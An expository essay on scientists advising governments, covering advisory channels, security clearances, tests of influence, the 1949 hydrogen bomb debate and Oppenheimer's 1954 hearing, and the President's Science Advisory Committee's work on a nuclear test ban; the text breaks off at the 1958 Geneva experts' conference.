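# Scientists as government advisers in nuclear, cryptography and climate policy

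## How scientists advise governments and how their influence can be judged

Scientific advice to government is the judgement that presidents, ministers and officials get from scientists on technical questions, such as whether a weapon would work, whether a code is secure, or how much the planet will warm. The practice is old, but the Second World War made it a permanent part of government, above all in the United States, where physicists built the atomic bomb and then stayed on as consultants. Pielke and Klein (2009), in *The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor*, put the number of scientists advising the US federal government at about 350 in 1950, many of them friends, or friends of friends. By 2003, about 8,000 scientists served on some 400 committees.

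Officials usually turn to scientific advisers to get criticism from people whose jobs do not depend on the answer, rather than to get information. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel explained why in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter of their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*. A department's staff and contractors produce plenty of facts, but every layer of the hierarchy can delete something before a paper reaches the top.

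Some of these critics are inside advisers, experts with an official role and access to the people who decide, usually on condition that they keep quiet about it. Others are outside experts, who work through publication, testimony, lawsuits or the press. Both have technical authority, meaning the weight a decision-maker gives to their judgement because of what they know. This is distinct from counterfactual influence, which is how much their advice changed what would otherwise have happened. An adviser can have technical authority without changing a decision, as Frank Press did when he was President Jimmy Carter's science adviser. Carter's political staff wanted him to promise that the country would draw 20% of its energy from renewable sources by 2000. Press thought the goal out of reach and would not endorse it, but Carter adopted it anyway. Press recalled that on this and other occasions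 the president said he agreed with the technical evaluation but would take another course for political reasons.

### The channels of advice

A dispute over pesticides in the early 1960s involved an outside expert, a national academy and a committee inside government, so it shows how differently the three work.

The outside expert was Rachel Carson, a biologist and popular writer with no official role. In *Silent Spring* (1962) she documented that the insecticide DDT lasts for years in the environment and returns to people in milk, eggs, meat and fish.

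The National Academy of Sciences had already looked at pesticides. Primack and von Hippel note in an appendix, *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, that the Academy is mainly an honorary society, but its 1863 charter obliges it to investigate and report "whenever called upon by any department of the Government". By their account, its pesticide reports were brief and undocumented. One gave two pages to wildlife losses from agricultural pest control, when farmers were using some 3 billion pounds of pesticide preparations a year. The committee published only what the relevant subcommittee had unanimously approved, and several members had close ties to manufacturers or to the Department of Agriculture. Its chairman, I. L. Baldwin, reviewed Carson's book in *Science* and cited the Academy's reports against her.

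The President's Science Advisory Committee advised presidents from inside government from 1957 to 1973. One of its members, the physicist Richard Garwin, circulated the magazine articles that became Rachel Carson's Silent Spring and pressed for an independent study. A panel met over eight months and heard from Department of Agriculture officials, company scientists and, for nearly a day, Carson herself. It recommended that the government aim to eliminate persistent toxic pesticides. President Kennedy released the report in May 1963 and said he had already asked the agencies to carry out its recommendations. But the panel had no power of its own. While it was still at work, the Department of Agriculture sprayed Norfolk, Virginia, with a chemical considerably more toxic than DDT, over the panel's vigorous objections.

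Primack and von Hippel call this a success story, but add that the advisory system rarely raises a significant new issue by itself. The panel would probably not have existed without Carson.

A government can also commission a study from an outside group. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has studied classified technical questions for the US government since 1960. In the summer of 1966, its members examined the bombing of North Vietnam and concluded, on technical rather than moral grounds, that it was ineffective. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara attached their conclusions to a memorandum opposing heavier bombing. President Johnson was not persuaded and the bombing continued, but the military built part of an electronic barrier that the scientists had proposed as an alternative. One leader of the study later resigned from all his advisory posts and told Primack and von Hippel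 that "whatever advice you give the military will be twisted."

International assessment bodies are less directly involved in individual decisions. They review published research and report what is known, usually without recommending a policy. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), set up in 1988. Its member governments approve the short summary of each report line by line.

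In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that all scientific advisory committees face conflicting demands, because governments and the public expect them to be both neutral and useful. Useful advice requires judgements about goals and about how to act under uncertainty, and a committee that makes those judgements loses some of the neutrality on which its authority rests. An assessment body gives up some usefulness to stay neutral, while a president's own committee tends to give up some neutrality to be useful.

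### What a security clearance gives and what it costs

Advice on weapons and codes often depends on secret information. To see it, a scientist needs a security clearance, which the government grants after investigating the person and can later withdraw. In the United States, the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* lists two further conditions. The person must sign a contract never to disclose classified information to anyone without authorisation, and must need the particular information for official duties. Passing defence secrets to someone not entitled to them can lead to ten years in prison.

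In return, the adviser gets the facts the decision depends on and can be consulted at short notice. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a former analyst at the Rand Corporation, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. An outside consultant then wrote a letter, now in the CIA's online reading room, warning against stripping consultants like himself of their clearances. He admitted that he had not looked at a secret document in many months, but said that while his clearance was current the government could call him in "at a moment's notice", without waiting for a new investigation.

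In return for access, advisers are expected to keep quiet about much more than the law requires. Their contract covers classified facts, but officials generally also expect them to be discreet about their advice and to accept the final decision. Primack and von Hippel examined this bargain in another chapter, *The Advisor's Dilemma*. An adviser who goes public is likely to lose access, may be replaced by a yes-man, and has little confidence that speaking out will work. In the cases Primack and von Hippel studied, advisers directly contradicted administration spokesmen only when those spokesmen had misquoted them by name.

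Some advisers defended keeping quiet by comparing themselves to lawyers, who owe their clients confidentiality. Primack and von Hippel replied that a lawyer serves one side of a contest, so the comparison makes Congress and the public the president's opponents and leaves them with hardly any lawyers. Other advisers said that only the president answers to the voters, and that an adviser's duty ends once the president is well informed. The two physicists answered that citizens have the final responsibility in a democracy and cannot exercise it without the facts.

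Some advisers stay quiet about one decision so that they will be heard on the next, and this reason for silence is harder to dismiss. Primack and von Hippel thought that people systematically misjudge this trade-off, because they know how hard the present fight is but only imagine the future ones. They did not measure the error, and an adviser who will be consulted on something larger next year may be right to wait. However, an adviser can use the same reasoning to justify silence every year.

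Ellsberg described a different problem with high security clearances. By his own account, reprinted in Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010), he warned Henry Kissinger, then about to become national security adviser, that people who hold them start by asking of each outsider, "would he say this if he knew what I know?" This is so tiring that they give it up and stop listening, and end up "incapable of learning from most people in the world". If he was right, officials with high clearances are less likely to listen to outsiders, however good the outsiders' evidence.

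### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The main American law on advisory committees, by contrast, favours openness. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, after an inquiry into how many committees the government had and how inconsistently they worked. The Act covers groups that a president or agency sets up or controls to get advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) sets out the requirements. The membership must fairly balance "the points of view represented". The committee needs a charter, and the agency must normally announce meetings 15 days ahead, admit the public, keep detailed minutes and open the records. It may close a meeting for certain reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. Officials may reject the advice. The Act does not cover subcommittees that report only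 to their parent committee, or people whom an agency gathers to give advice individually. In the 2023 fiscal year the government reported 1,021 committees under the Act.

Opponents of a panel can also sue under the Act. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had acted unlawfully in assembling its Climate Working Group, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). In November the Project On Government Oversight and two other watchdog groups sued over Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on the future of warfare whose members include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, both leaders of defence contractors. Their *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the panel has no charter, meets in private and has no members to balance those with a financial stake in its findings.

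### Four tests of influence

It is easy to read influence into any decision that agrees with the advice before it. Four questions make that harder.

1. Timing: did the advice come before the decision?
2. Match: did the decision agree with the advice?
3. Counterfactual: would the decision have been the same without the advice, given the other interests in play?
4. Durability: did the result last?

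Many claims about advisers' influence get the timing wrong, because officials sometimes appoint a panel to endorse a choice they have already made. Primack and von Hippel call this "legitimizing". The relevant date is when the decision-maker made up their mind, which can be months before the announcement.

Policy often matches scientists' advice only in part, as with JASON's barrier, and even a perfect match may be weak evidence of influence. Officials tend to pick advisers whose politics resemble their own, so the two may have agreed before they met.

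The most important question in judging scientists' influence is what the government would have done if their advice had been different or absent. In an invented example, a government plans a chain of coastal radar stations at a cost of 400 million. A committee of physicists studies the design, finds that it would miss low-flying aircraft and recommends cancellation. Six weeks later the defence minister cancels the project and thanks the committee. The decision follows the advice and matches it exactly, but the minister would have cancelled the project even if the physicists had praised it or never met. The finance ministry had already removed the money from its draft budget, the air force wanted to spend it on fighters, and he was looking for a respectable reason to cancel.

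The influence of the advice is *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the chance of cancellation with the advice and *p*₀ is the chance without it. In the radar case, *p*₀ might be 0.95 and *p*₁ 0.97, a difference of 0.02. If funding had been secure and the air force had wanted the radar, *p*₀ might have been 0.3 and *p*₁ 0.8, a difference of 0.5. The influence would then be 25 times as large, even though the committee, its report and the minister's announcement could be identical in both cases.

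Historians can't look up *p*₀ in an archive, but they can look for evidence of what officials intended before they saw the advice, whether other powerful parties wanted the same result, and what rival advisers were recommending. The pesticide panel does fairly well on these criteria. The Department of Agriculture and the Academy's committees were both telling the government that heavy pesticide use was acceptable, so the president was unlikely to have heard the panel's conclusions through his usual channels. Carson deserves some of the credit, because her book had made the subject hard to avoid. The panel's record on durability is mixed. Federal policy began to move away from mass spraying to eradicate insects, but groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund had to work for roughly another decade to curb commercial misuse of persistent pesticides.

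Advice may have had an effect even when the resulting policy does not match it. JASON's study did not stop the bombing, but it appears to have influenced a defence secretary, and it did lead to part of a barrier being built. It is unclear whether the barrier was an improvement, and this kind of influence is not always what the adviser hoped for.

### Memoirs and famous cases

Much of the evidence on whether governments would have decided differently without scientists' advice comes from the advisers themselves, because the meetings were private and the papers often secret for decades. Advisers remember their own memoranda vividly but may never have known about the budget note or the senator's telephone call that settled the matter. Edward David, science adviser to President Nixon, told Pielke and Klein that White House staff considered cancelling the last two Apollo flights for fear of an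 accident before the 1972 election. He wrote to the president that the nation had paid for everything except the fuel, and suggested moving Apollo 17 to December, after the vote. Both missions flew. David's account of his role may well be true, but he is its source, and NASA had good reasons of its own to fly the hardware it had built.

Concern for reputation also affects advisers' accounts of their influence. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, wrote in 1963 that his predecessor James Killian and the president's committee had made possible many decisions that were "impossible otherwise", but he was praising an office he then held. Pielke and Klein, who interviewed seven science advisers, concluded that the post was highly influential only briefly, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and that scientists have since turned those years into a myth.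 Donald Hornig, who served President Johnson, could not recall ever being asked to arbitrate a scientific question. His testimony deserves more weight than Wiesner's because people seldom make up claims that diminish their own importance.

The choice of cases adds a bias that better memoirs would not correct. Most government advisers review grant applications or help choose materials for military equipment, and few people write books about them. The episodes that become famous involve a dramatic overruling, a public fight or an adviser who lost his position. Participants then choose which of these episodes to write about. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) surveys scientists who tried to change nuclear weapons policy "for the better", and includes an effort von Hippel himself joined to verify a halt in Soviet nuclear tests. A list chosen this way will include few scientists who pressed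 successfully for more weapons, or whose advice was followed and turned out to be wrong.

Famous cases can show how advice succeeds or fails, sometimes in great detail, but not how often. Eight well-documented episodes give no usable estimate of an adviser's chances of success when more than a thousand committees can be at work in a single year. The direction of the sample's bias is also unclear, because it omits both unpublicized failures and unpublicized successes, such as when an engineer talks a department out of a bad design before anyone else hears of it.

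## The hydrogen bomb decision and the removal of Oppenheimer, 1944–1954

The most famous of these cases began inside the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Before the first bomb was finished, its scientists were already debating how the weapon would affect world politics, and several took their arguments to the people in charge. In 1954 the government withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, after he had advised against building the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

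### Appeals to Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned in England how far the atomic bomb project had got. He foresaw an arms race with the Soviet Union. To prevent it, he wanted Britain and the United States to offer Stalin shared control of atomic energy early, while the offer would still look friendly. In a memorandum of July 1944, quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

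Bohr had remarkable access to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. Churchill saw him on 16 May for half of the promised hour, and Roosevelt talked with him for an hour and a half on 26 August, according to the newsletter essay *The thinkability of nuclear weapons*. Oppenheimer recalled in a 1964 essay in The New York Review of Books that Churchill spent the first meeting bickering with his own science adviser, Lord Cherwell, while Bohr could hardly talk. Roosevelt was much more encouraging. But in September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home, Hyde Park, and their *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944) rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb and ordered steps to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Oppenheimer thought they had completely misunderstood Bohr, who had never proposed telling the world and wanted a private conversation with Stalin first. Bohr never got through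 to Roosevelt again.

Roosevelt also left out his official advisers. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research, complained in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that the president had discussed atomic relations with Britain without first consulting the people who had thought carefully about the subject.

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried next. In the spring of 1945 he got an appointment at the White House, which sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan and proposed that scientists advise the cabinet directly. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) quotes Byrnes's reaction: Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me".

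Szilard's colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory then set out the fullest case against a surprise attack. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, reasoned that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, because Soviet physicists already understood the basic science. The country could not corner the world's uranium, and a larger stockpile would not make it safe, because the weapon favoured whoever struck first. They concluded that only international agreement could protect it, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement required. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

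They also argued that even if no agreement was possible, the United States should delay revealing that the bomb worked, because its lead would grow in the meantime. They guessed that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years later and a true hydrogen bomb ten years later.

This good forecast came too late. War Secretary Henry Stimson had set up an Interim Committee on atomic policy, and on 1 June, ten days before the date on the Franck Report, it agreed to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that historians believe Truman decided that same day, after seeing Byrnes. Because the committee's members were civilians, the government could say that the decision came from people "well removed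 from the immediate influence of men in uniform", in words quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

The committee asked its scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton about a demonstration. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They noted that their colleagues disagreed with one another, and they claimed no "special competence" in political and military problems. They also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used. The only result was a casual remark at the Potsdam conference in July, when Truman told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

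Szilard tried once more with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which he and 69 others in Chicago signed. It was dated 17 July, the day after the first bomb test. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller considered collecting signatures too, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it, saying scientists had no business meddling in politics. Compton sent the petition to Kenneth Nichols, an army engineer, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves kept it until August, and one of Stimson's assistants then filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

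### The campaign for civilian control

A few months later many of the same scientists won a political fight against the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted to govern atomic research in peacetime. Younger scientists feared that it would put even university physics under military secrecy. According to von Hippel, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly, while the younger scientists sent representatives to Washington to stop it. Within a month these volunteers had an office and had founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. By the end of 1945 the bill had stalled, and in August 1946 Truman signed a different one.

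The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of nuclear research and weapons production. The scientists did not get everything they wanted, because Congress added a military liaison committee and severe secrecy rules, with the death penalty for the worst disclosures.

Prestige can't explain why they succeeded here and failed in 1945, because the same scientists were campaigning unsuccessfully for international control of atomic energy. According to Inkstick, four of them at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee, wrote to 154 prominent people about creating a world government. More than 100 replied, but no government took up the idea.

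The main difference was who had to be persuaded. A handful of men decided in secret, during a war, to use the bomb, and scientists who objected could not legally tell anyone else that there was a decision to make. A law needs majorities in both houses of Congress, and after Hiroshima members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet people who could explain the atom. The scientists were also asking for much less. Bohr and Franck wanted a president to give up a military advantage, whereas the campaigners of 1945 wanted Congress to prefer one American agency to another, and many politicians already disliked the idea of generals running a new industry in peacetime. Those politicians might have amended the bill anyway, but the War Department had hoped to pass it quickly, and the scientists helped cause a delay that gave the bill's opponents time to write an alternative.

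Their influence did not last. Von Hippel notes that it faded once the public lost interest and the scientists went back to their laboratories.

### The report of October 1949

The 1946 law also gave the new commission a General Advisory Committee (GAC) of scientists and engineers, and Oppenheimer became its first chairman. The government therefore had a formal source of scientific advice when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Most experts had expected a Soviet bomb to take four or five years, and Michael Krepon's *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* names Bush and Groves as the prominent exceptions.

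Some scientists and officials wanted to respond with a "Super", or hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. The Super would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it would make the explosion bigger, with no obvious limit.

The General Advisory Committee (GAC) met on 29 and 30 October 1949 to consider an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of its nine members attended, and none would endorse the proposal. They did not oppose all nuclear weapons, and their report also recommended studying how to produce more bomb material and doing more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

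The committee gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But the design would almost certainly need tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen that has to be made in reactors, and only a full test could show whether it worked. The committee expected a bomb some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, able to devastate hundreds of square miles. It could not tell whether this would be a cheaper way to destroy a given area, but it thought smaller Supers had no chance of competing with ordinary atomic bombs on cost.

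The members disagreed about what the United States should promise, so they attached two statements. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed the majority annex. They argued that a bomb with no upper limit on its explosive power was useful only for devastating a vast area, so using it would mean choosing to slaughter civilians, and it "might become a weapon of genocide". They also argued that an American programme would not deter the Russians from building their own Super, and that if the Russians used one, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. They concluded that nobody should ever produce the weapon.

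Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote the minority annex, which condemned the Super more harshly on moral grounds than the majority did, but made a more conditional policy recommendation. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They relied on their view that, even without inspectors, other countries could very probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

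The committee's members had more expertise on some of these questions than on others. Few people could challenge them on how deuterium burns. But whether atomic bombs would be an adequate answer to a Soviet Super depended partly on Soviet leaders and American allies, whom generals and diplomats could also claim to understand.

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two over the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". Its chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised Truman against developing it at that time. Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to try secret talks with Moscow first, and to develop the bomb if the talks failed and the Defense Department agreed. All five accepted the same technical premises. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), the commission told the president that the weapon would more likely than not work, and that the Russians could probably build one about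 as fast as the Americans. Smyth, the only scientist among the five, added that he was "keenly aware of my lack of special competence in this field".

### The case for the Super

Teller had been pursuing a hydrogen bomb since the war. In October 1949 Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez lobbied for it in Washington, and a congressional subcommittee came back enthusiastic from Berkeley and Los Alamos. In its memorandum, the commission complained that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project". Strauss, a financier with close ties to the navy, wrote to Truman in November urging him to give the bomb the highest priority.

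Supporters of the Super argued that the Russians would build the weapon if they could, whatever the Americans did, and that the United States needed to have it too. Dean similarly told Truman that renouncing it would grant Moscow a potential monopoly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed, as did Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy. The GAC reconsidered the question in December, and no member wanted to change position.

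Truman asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence for a joint recommendation on the hydrogen bomb, and they brought it to him on 31 January 1950. According to Lilienthal, Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and ended the meeting after about seven minutes. He announced the same day that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

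The GAC gave its advice in time and through the proper channel, and the president received it. The advice may have delayed his decision by a few weeks, but evidence that it did more is hard to find. The military, leading members of Congress and two of the five commissioners were pressing for the opposite decision.

### The Teller–Ulam design

The hydrogen bomb design under debate would not have worked. During 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others at Los Alamos calculated that Teller's design needed far more tritium than he had estimated, and that even then the fusion reaction would probably die out. Early in 1951 Ulam suggested using an atomic bomb to compress a separate mass of fusion fuel before igniting it. Teller realised that radiation from the atomic bomb could compress the fuel, because it would arrive before the blast. Compressed fuel burns much faster, so enough of it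 can react before the weapon flies apart. In November 1952 the United States tested a device of this kind in the Pacific, with about 700 times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb.

Oppenheimer stopped resisting once he saw the new design, and later testified that it was "technically so sweet" that one could not argue with it. His opposition in 1949 had apparently depended more on the poor state of the physics than a reader of the majority annex would think. The committee had also been wrong about small hydrogen bombs. The new design eventually made them practical, which undermined the premise that the weapon was useful only for destroying very large areas. The bomb's advocates had hardly judged better, since they had demanded an all-out effort on an earlier design that was a dead end.

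The physicist Herbert York, who ran the country's second weapons laboratory in the 1950s, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the advice against developing the hydrogen bomb was basically correct. The dates support him, since the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb until November 1955 and the Americans had a half-megaton fission bomb by late 1952. Waiting would therefore have been less dangerous than Strauss feared. The hope that American restraint would set an example looks weaker. Soviet physicists were already working on hydrogen bombs before Truman decided, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness.

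### The hearing of 1954

Oppenheimer left the GAC in 1952 when his term ended, but he kept his clearance as a consultant. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide who had wanted the hydrogen bomb, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. Strauss now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. In December its general manager, Nichols, who had passed Szilard's petition up to Groves in 1945, sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges.

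Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives, and the false story he had told security officers about a wartime approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The last charge concerned his advice. It alleged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and kept opposing it after Truman's decision, and that this had discouraged other scientists from working on it. Oppenheimer denied ever urging anyone not to work on the bomb.

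A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, cross-examined Oppenheimer on the wording of the GAC's report. In the extracts printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer concedes that the majority annex opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. Robb also challenged his claim that the GAC had been unanimous. Glenn Seaborg, who had missed the October meeting, had written beforehand that he would need good arguments to oppose the Super. Alvarez testified that several physicists had favoured the bomb early that October and then "quite drastically" changed their views, and Robb used his questions to encourage the board to suspect Oppenheimer's influence. Teller said he would feel "personally more secure" if public matters rested in other hands.

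The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The dissenter, the chemist Ward Evans, was the only scientist on the board. On 29 June, a day before the clearance was due to expire, the commission upheld the result by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting. The commission's majority cited defects in Oppenheimer's character and his associations, and did not base its decision on his conduct over the hydrogen bomb.

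The Federation of American Scientists filled its *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954) with protests from scientists. The issue quoted the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop, who reported that scientists thought the charges irrelevant to security whether or not they were true. Although the commission's final opinion did not rest on Oppenheimer's advice, other advisers had reason to fear that unwelcome advice could appear in a security file years later. It is hard to know how many softened their advice as a result. They did not leave in large numbers. Rabi, who had called the Super evil, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the GAC and stayed on. Many physicists shunned Teller, but he remained influential in government into the 1980s, when he promoted missile defence in space.

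In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (Granholm, 2022), she said the commission had used a flawed process and broken its own regulations.

### Lack of access or lack of agreement

Lack of access to the people who decided could explain only some of these defeats. It fits Szilard's petition, and perhaps the Franck Report. When James Franck took the report to Washington, an aide of Stimson's lied to him, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and Stimson may never have read it. But Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill, and the commission sent the GAC's report to the president.

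Palladium draws the lesson that "genius, technical expertise, and access do not guarantee that decision-makers will listen". By its account, Bush got his way in Washington because he had an organisation, knew how the government worked and left policy to statesmen, while Szilard had none of these advantages and wanted to make policy himself. That lesson is hard to dispute. A stronger version is that the only reliable way to affect a decision is to be the person who makes it. The usual reply is that this generalises from one unusual case, a secret wartime weapon that leaders already intended to use. Bush is a counterexample, since in 1940 he won Roosevelt's approval for a new weapons research agency in under ten minutes. The campaigners of 1945–46 are another, as are, on the political scientist Emanuel Adler's account, the arms-control experts of the following decades.

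The evidence better supports the other explanation, that scientists were divided and that strategy was not theirs to decide. In both 1945 and 1949, officials could find eminent physicists on either side. The scientists also repeatedly said they had no special authority on policy. Franck's group said so when it opposed a surprise attack, as did the scientific panel when it saw no alternative to military use and Smyth when he voted against the Super. A president who accepted this could reasonably treat their views on strategy as those of well-informed citizens.

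Disagreement among experts can't fully explain the outcome, because a government that wants a weapon can nearly always find a physicist who wants it too. In 1949 the official advisers were about as united as such a committee ever gets. They were hurt more by a belief they shared with their opponents, that the Super could probably be made to work. Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, and the commissioners who opposed it also told him that they probably could. If the GAC had told him that Teller's design would fail, it would have been right, and its authority on that subject would have been hard to challenge. Truman might still have ordered more research, but the case for an all-out effort would have been much weaker. Los Alamos did the calculations on the design only after he had decided.

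## The President's Science Advisory Committee and the nuclear test ban, 1957–1963

President Truman approved the hydrogen bomb without questioning the physicists who had advised against it. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, brought a committee of scientists into the White House, and one of his first questions to them was whether the United States could safely stop testing nuclear weapons. Most of them hoped for a treaty banning all tests. After five years of argument over whether anyone could tell an underground test from an earthquake, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in 1963 that still allowed underground tests.

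### A committee in the White House

Truman set up a Science Advisory Committee in 1951 but never sought its advice, as Rigden recounts in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (2007). But in 1954 Eisenhower asked its members how to protect the country from surprise attack. The resulting study, led by James Killian, the president of MIT, proposed the U-2 spy plane.

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a bomb to Western Europe. Eisenhower met the committee eleven days later. Its chairman was I. I. Rabi, a friend from Eisenhower's years as president of Columbia University. Rabi told him that he needed a science adviser, and Killian added that the adviser would need a committee to support him. By December Eisenhower had given Killian the job and turned the old committee into the President's Science Advisory Committee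 (PSAC).

The President's Science Advisory Committee had 18 members, who met for two days a month beside the White House, according to Garwin's *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* (2012). About a dozen panels of 10 to 15 people did the detailed work. Each panel usually included one or two committee members, and its reports went to the president. Every member had a high-level security clearance. Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (2011) adds that Eisenhower gave Killian access to the plans of the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA.

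Most of the members were academic physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb or radar during the war and kept their university posts. They included Rabi and Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Herbert York, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered himself the token representative of the nuclear weapons establishment.

Eisenhower had good reasons to want advice from outside that establishment. The army, navy and air force were each promoting their own missiles. The air force drew up lists of targets to justify more bombs, then used the bombs to justify more aircraft. He had heard about testing mainly from people who wanted it to continue. Strauss, Teller and Lawrence, who had all pressed for the hydrogen bomb, met him in June 1955 and opposed a ban. Teller said halting tests would be "a crime against humanity".

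The committee's members could recommend cancelling a weapon without risking their jobs. In 1958 a panel under George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, called for an end to the Jupiter missile. Kistiakowsky succeeded Killian as science adviser in July 1959, and Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer from MIT, took over under President Kennedy in 1961. Killian, Kistiakowsky and Wiesner all had their own views on nuclear strategy. Many of the new advisers were committed to arms control before they arrived, so Eisenhower now heard their convictions as well as those he was already hearing.

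### The Bethe panel

Public pressure for a test ban began after 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific and accidentally contaminated a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash. All 23 men aboard fell ill and one died. Japan and India called for a halt to testing. Many physicists had a further reason to want a ban: without tests, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could easily develop new kinds of bomb.

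A ban would be of little use if one side could cheat undetected, so in January 1958 the National Security Council ordered a study of how to monitor one. Bethe chaired the working group, which had members from the AEC, the Defense Department, the CIA and PSAC. In its report, which the Office of the Historian has published as *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* with many figures still censored, the group thought a practical system could detect all tests except some small underground ones. The system would need about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, mobile teams with immediate access to suspicious sites, and some rights to fly over both countries.

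The main difficulty was telling bombs from earthquakes. The panel expected about 2,500 disturbances a year above a certain size in the two countries. Seismic stations could identify 88% of them as earthquakes, which left about 300 that might be bombs. The panel also warned that an explosion surrounded by compressible material could send out a much weaker signal than usual, although Teller complained that it had ignored deliberate evasion.

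The panel could not agree on whether a halt to testing would help or hurt the United States militarily, but in April PSAC's members, with one dissent, recommended stopping tests in principle. Killian, Rabi and Bethe told Eisenhower that American weapons were better than Soviet ones and that a ban would preserve that lead.

By then the Soviet Union had announced that it was stopping its tests, nine days after finishing a long series. Eisenhower called this a gimmick, but it put him under pressure. He proposed that scientists from both sides first work out how to monitor a ban. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but then agreed to the proposal.

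### The Geneva Conference of Experts

The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that he did not expect the American scientists to need political guidance. The Soviet government sent a senior diplomat along with its scientists.

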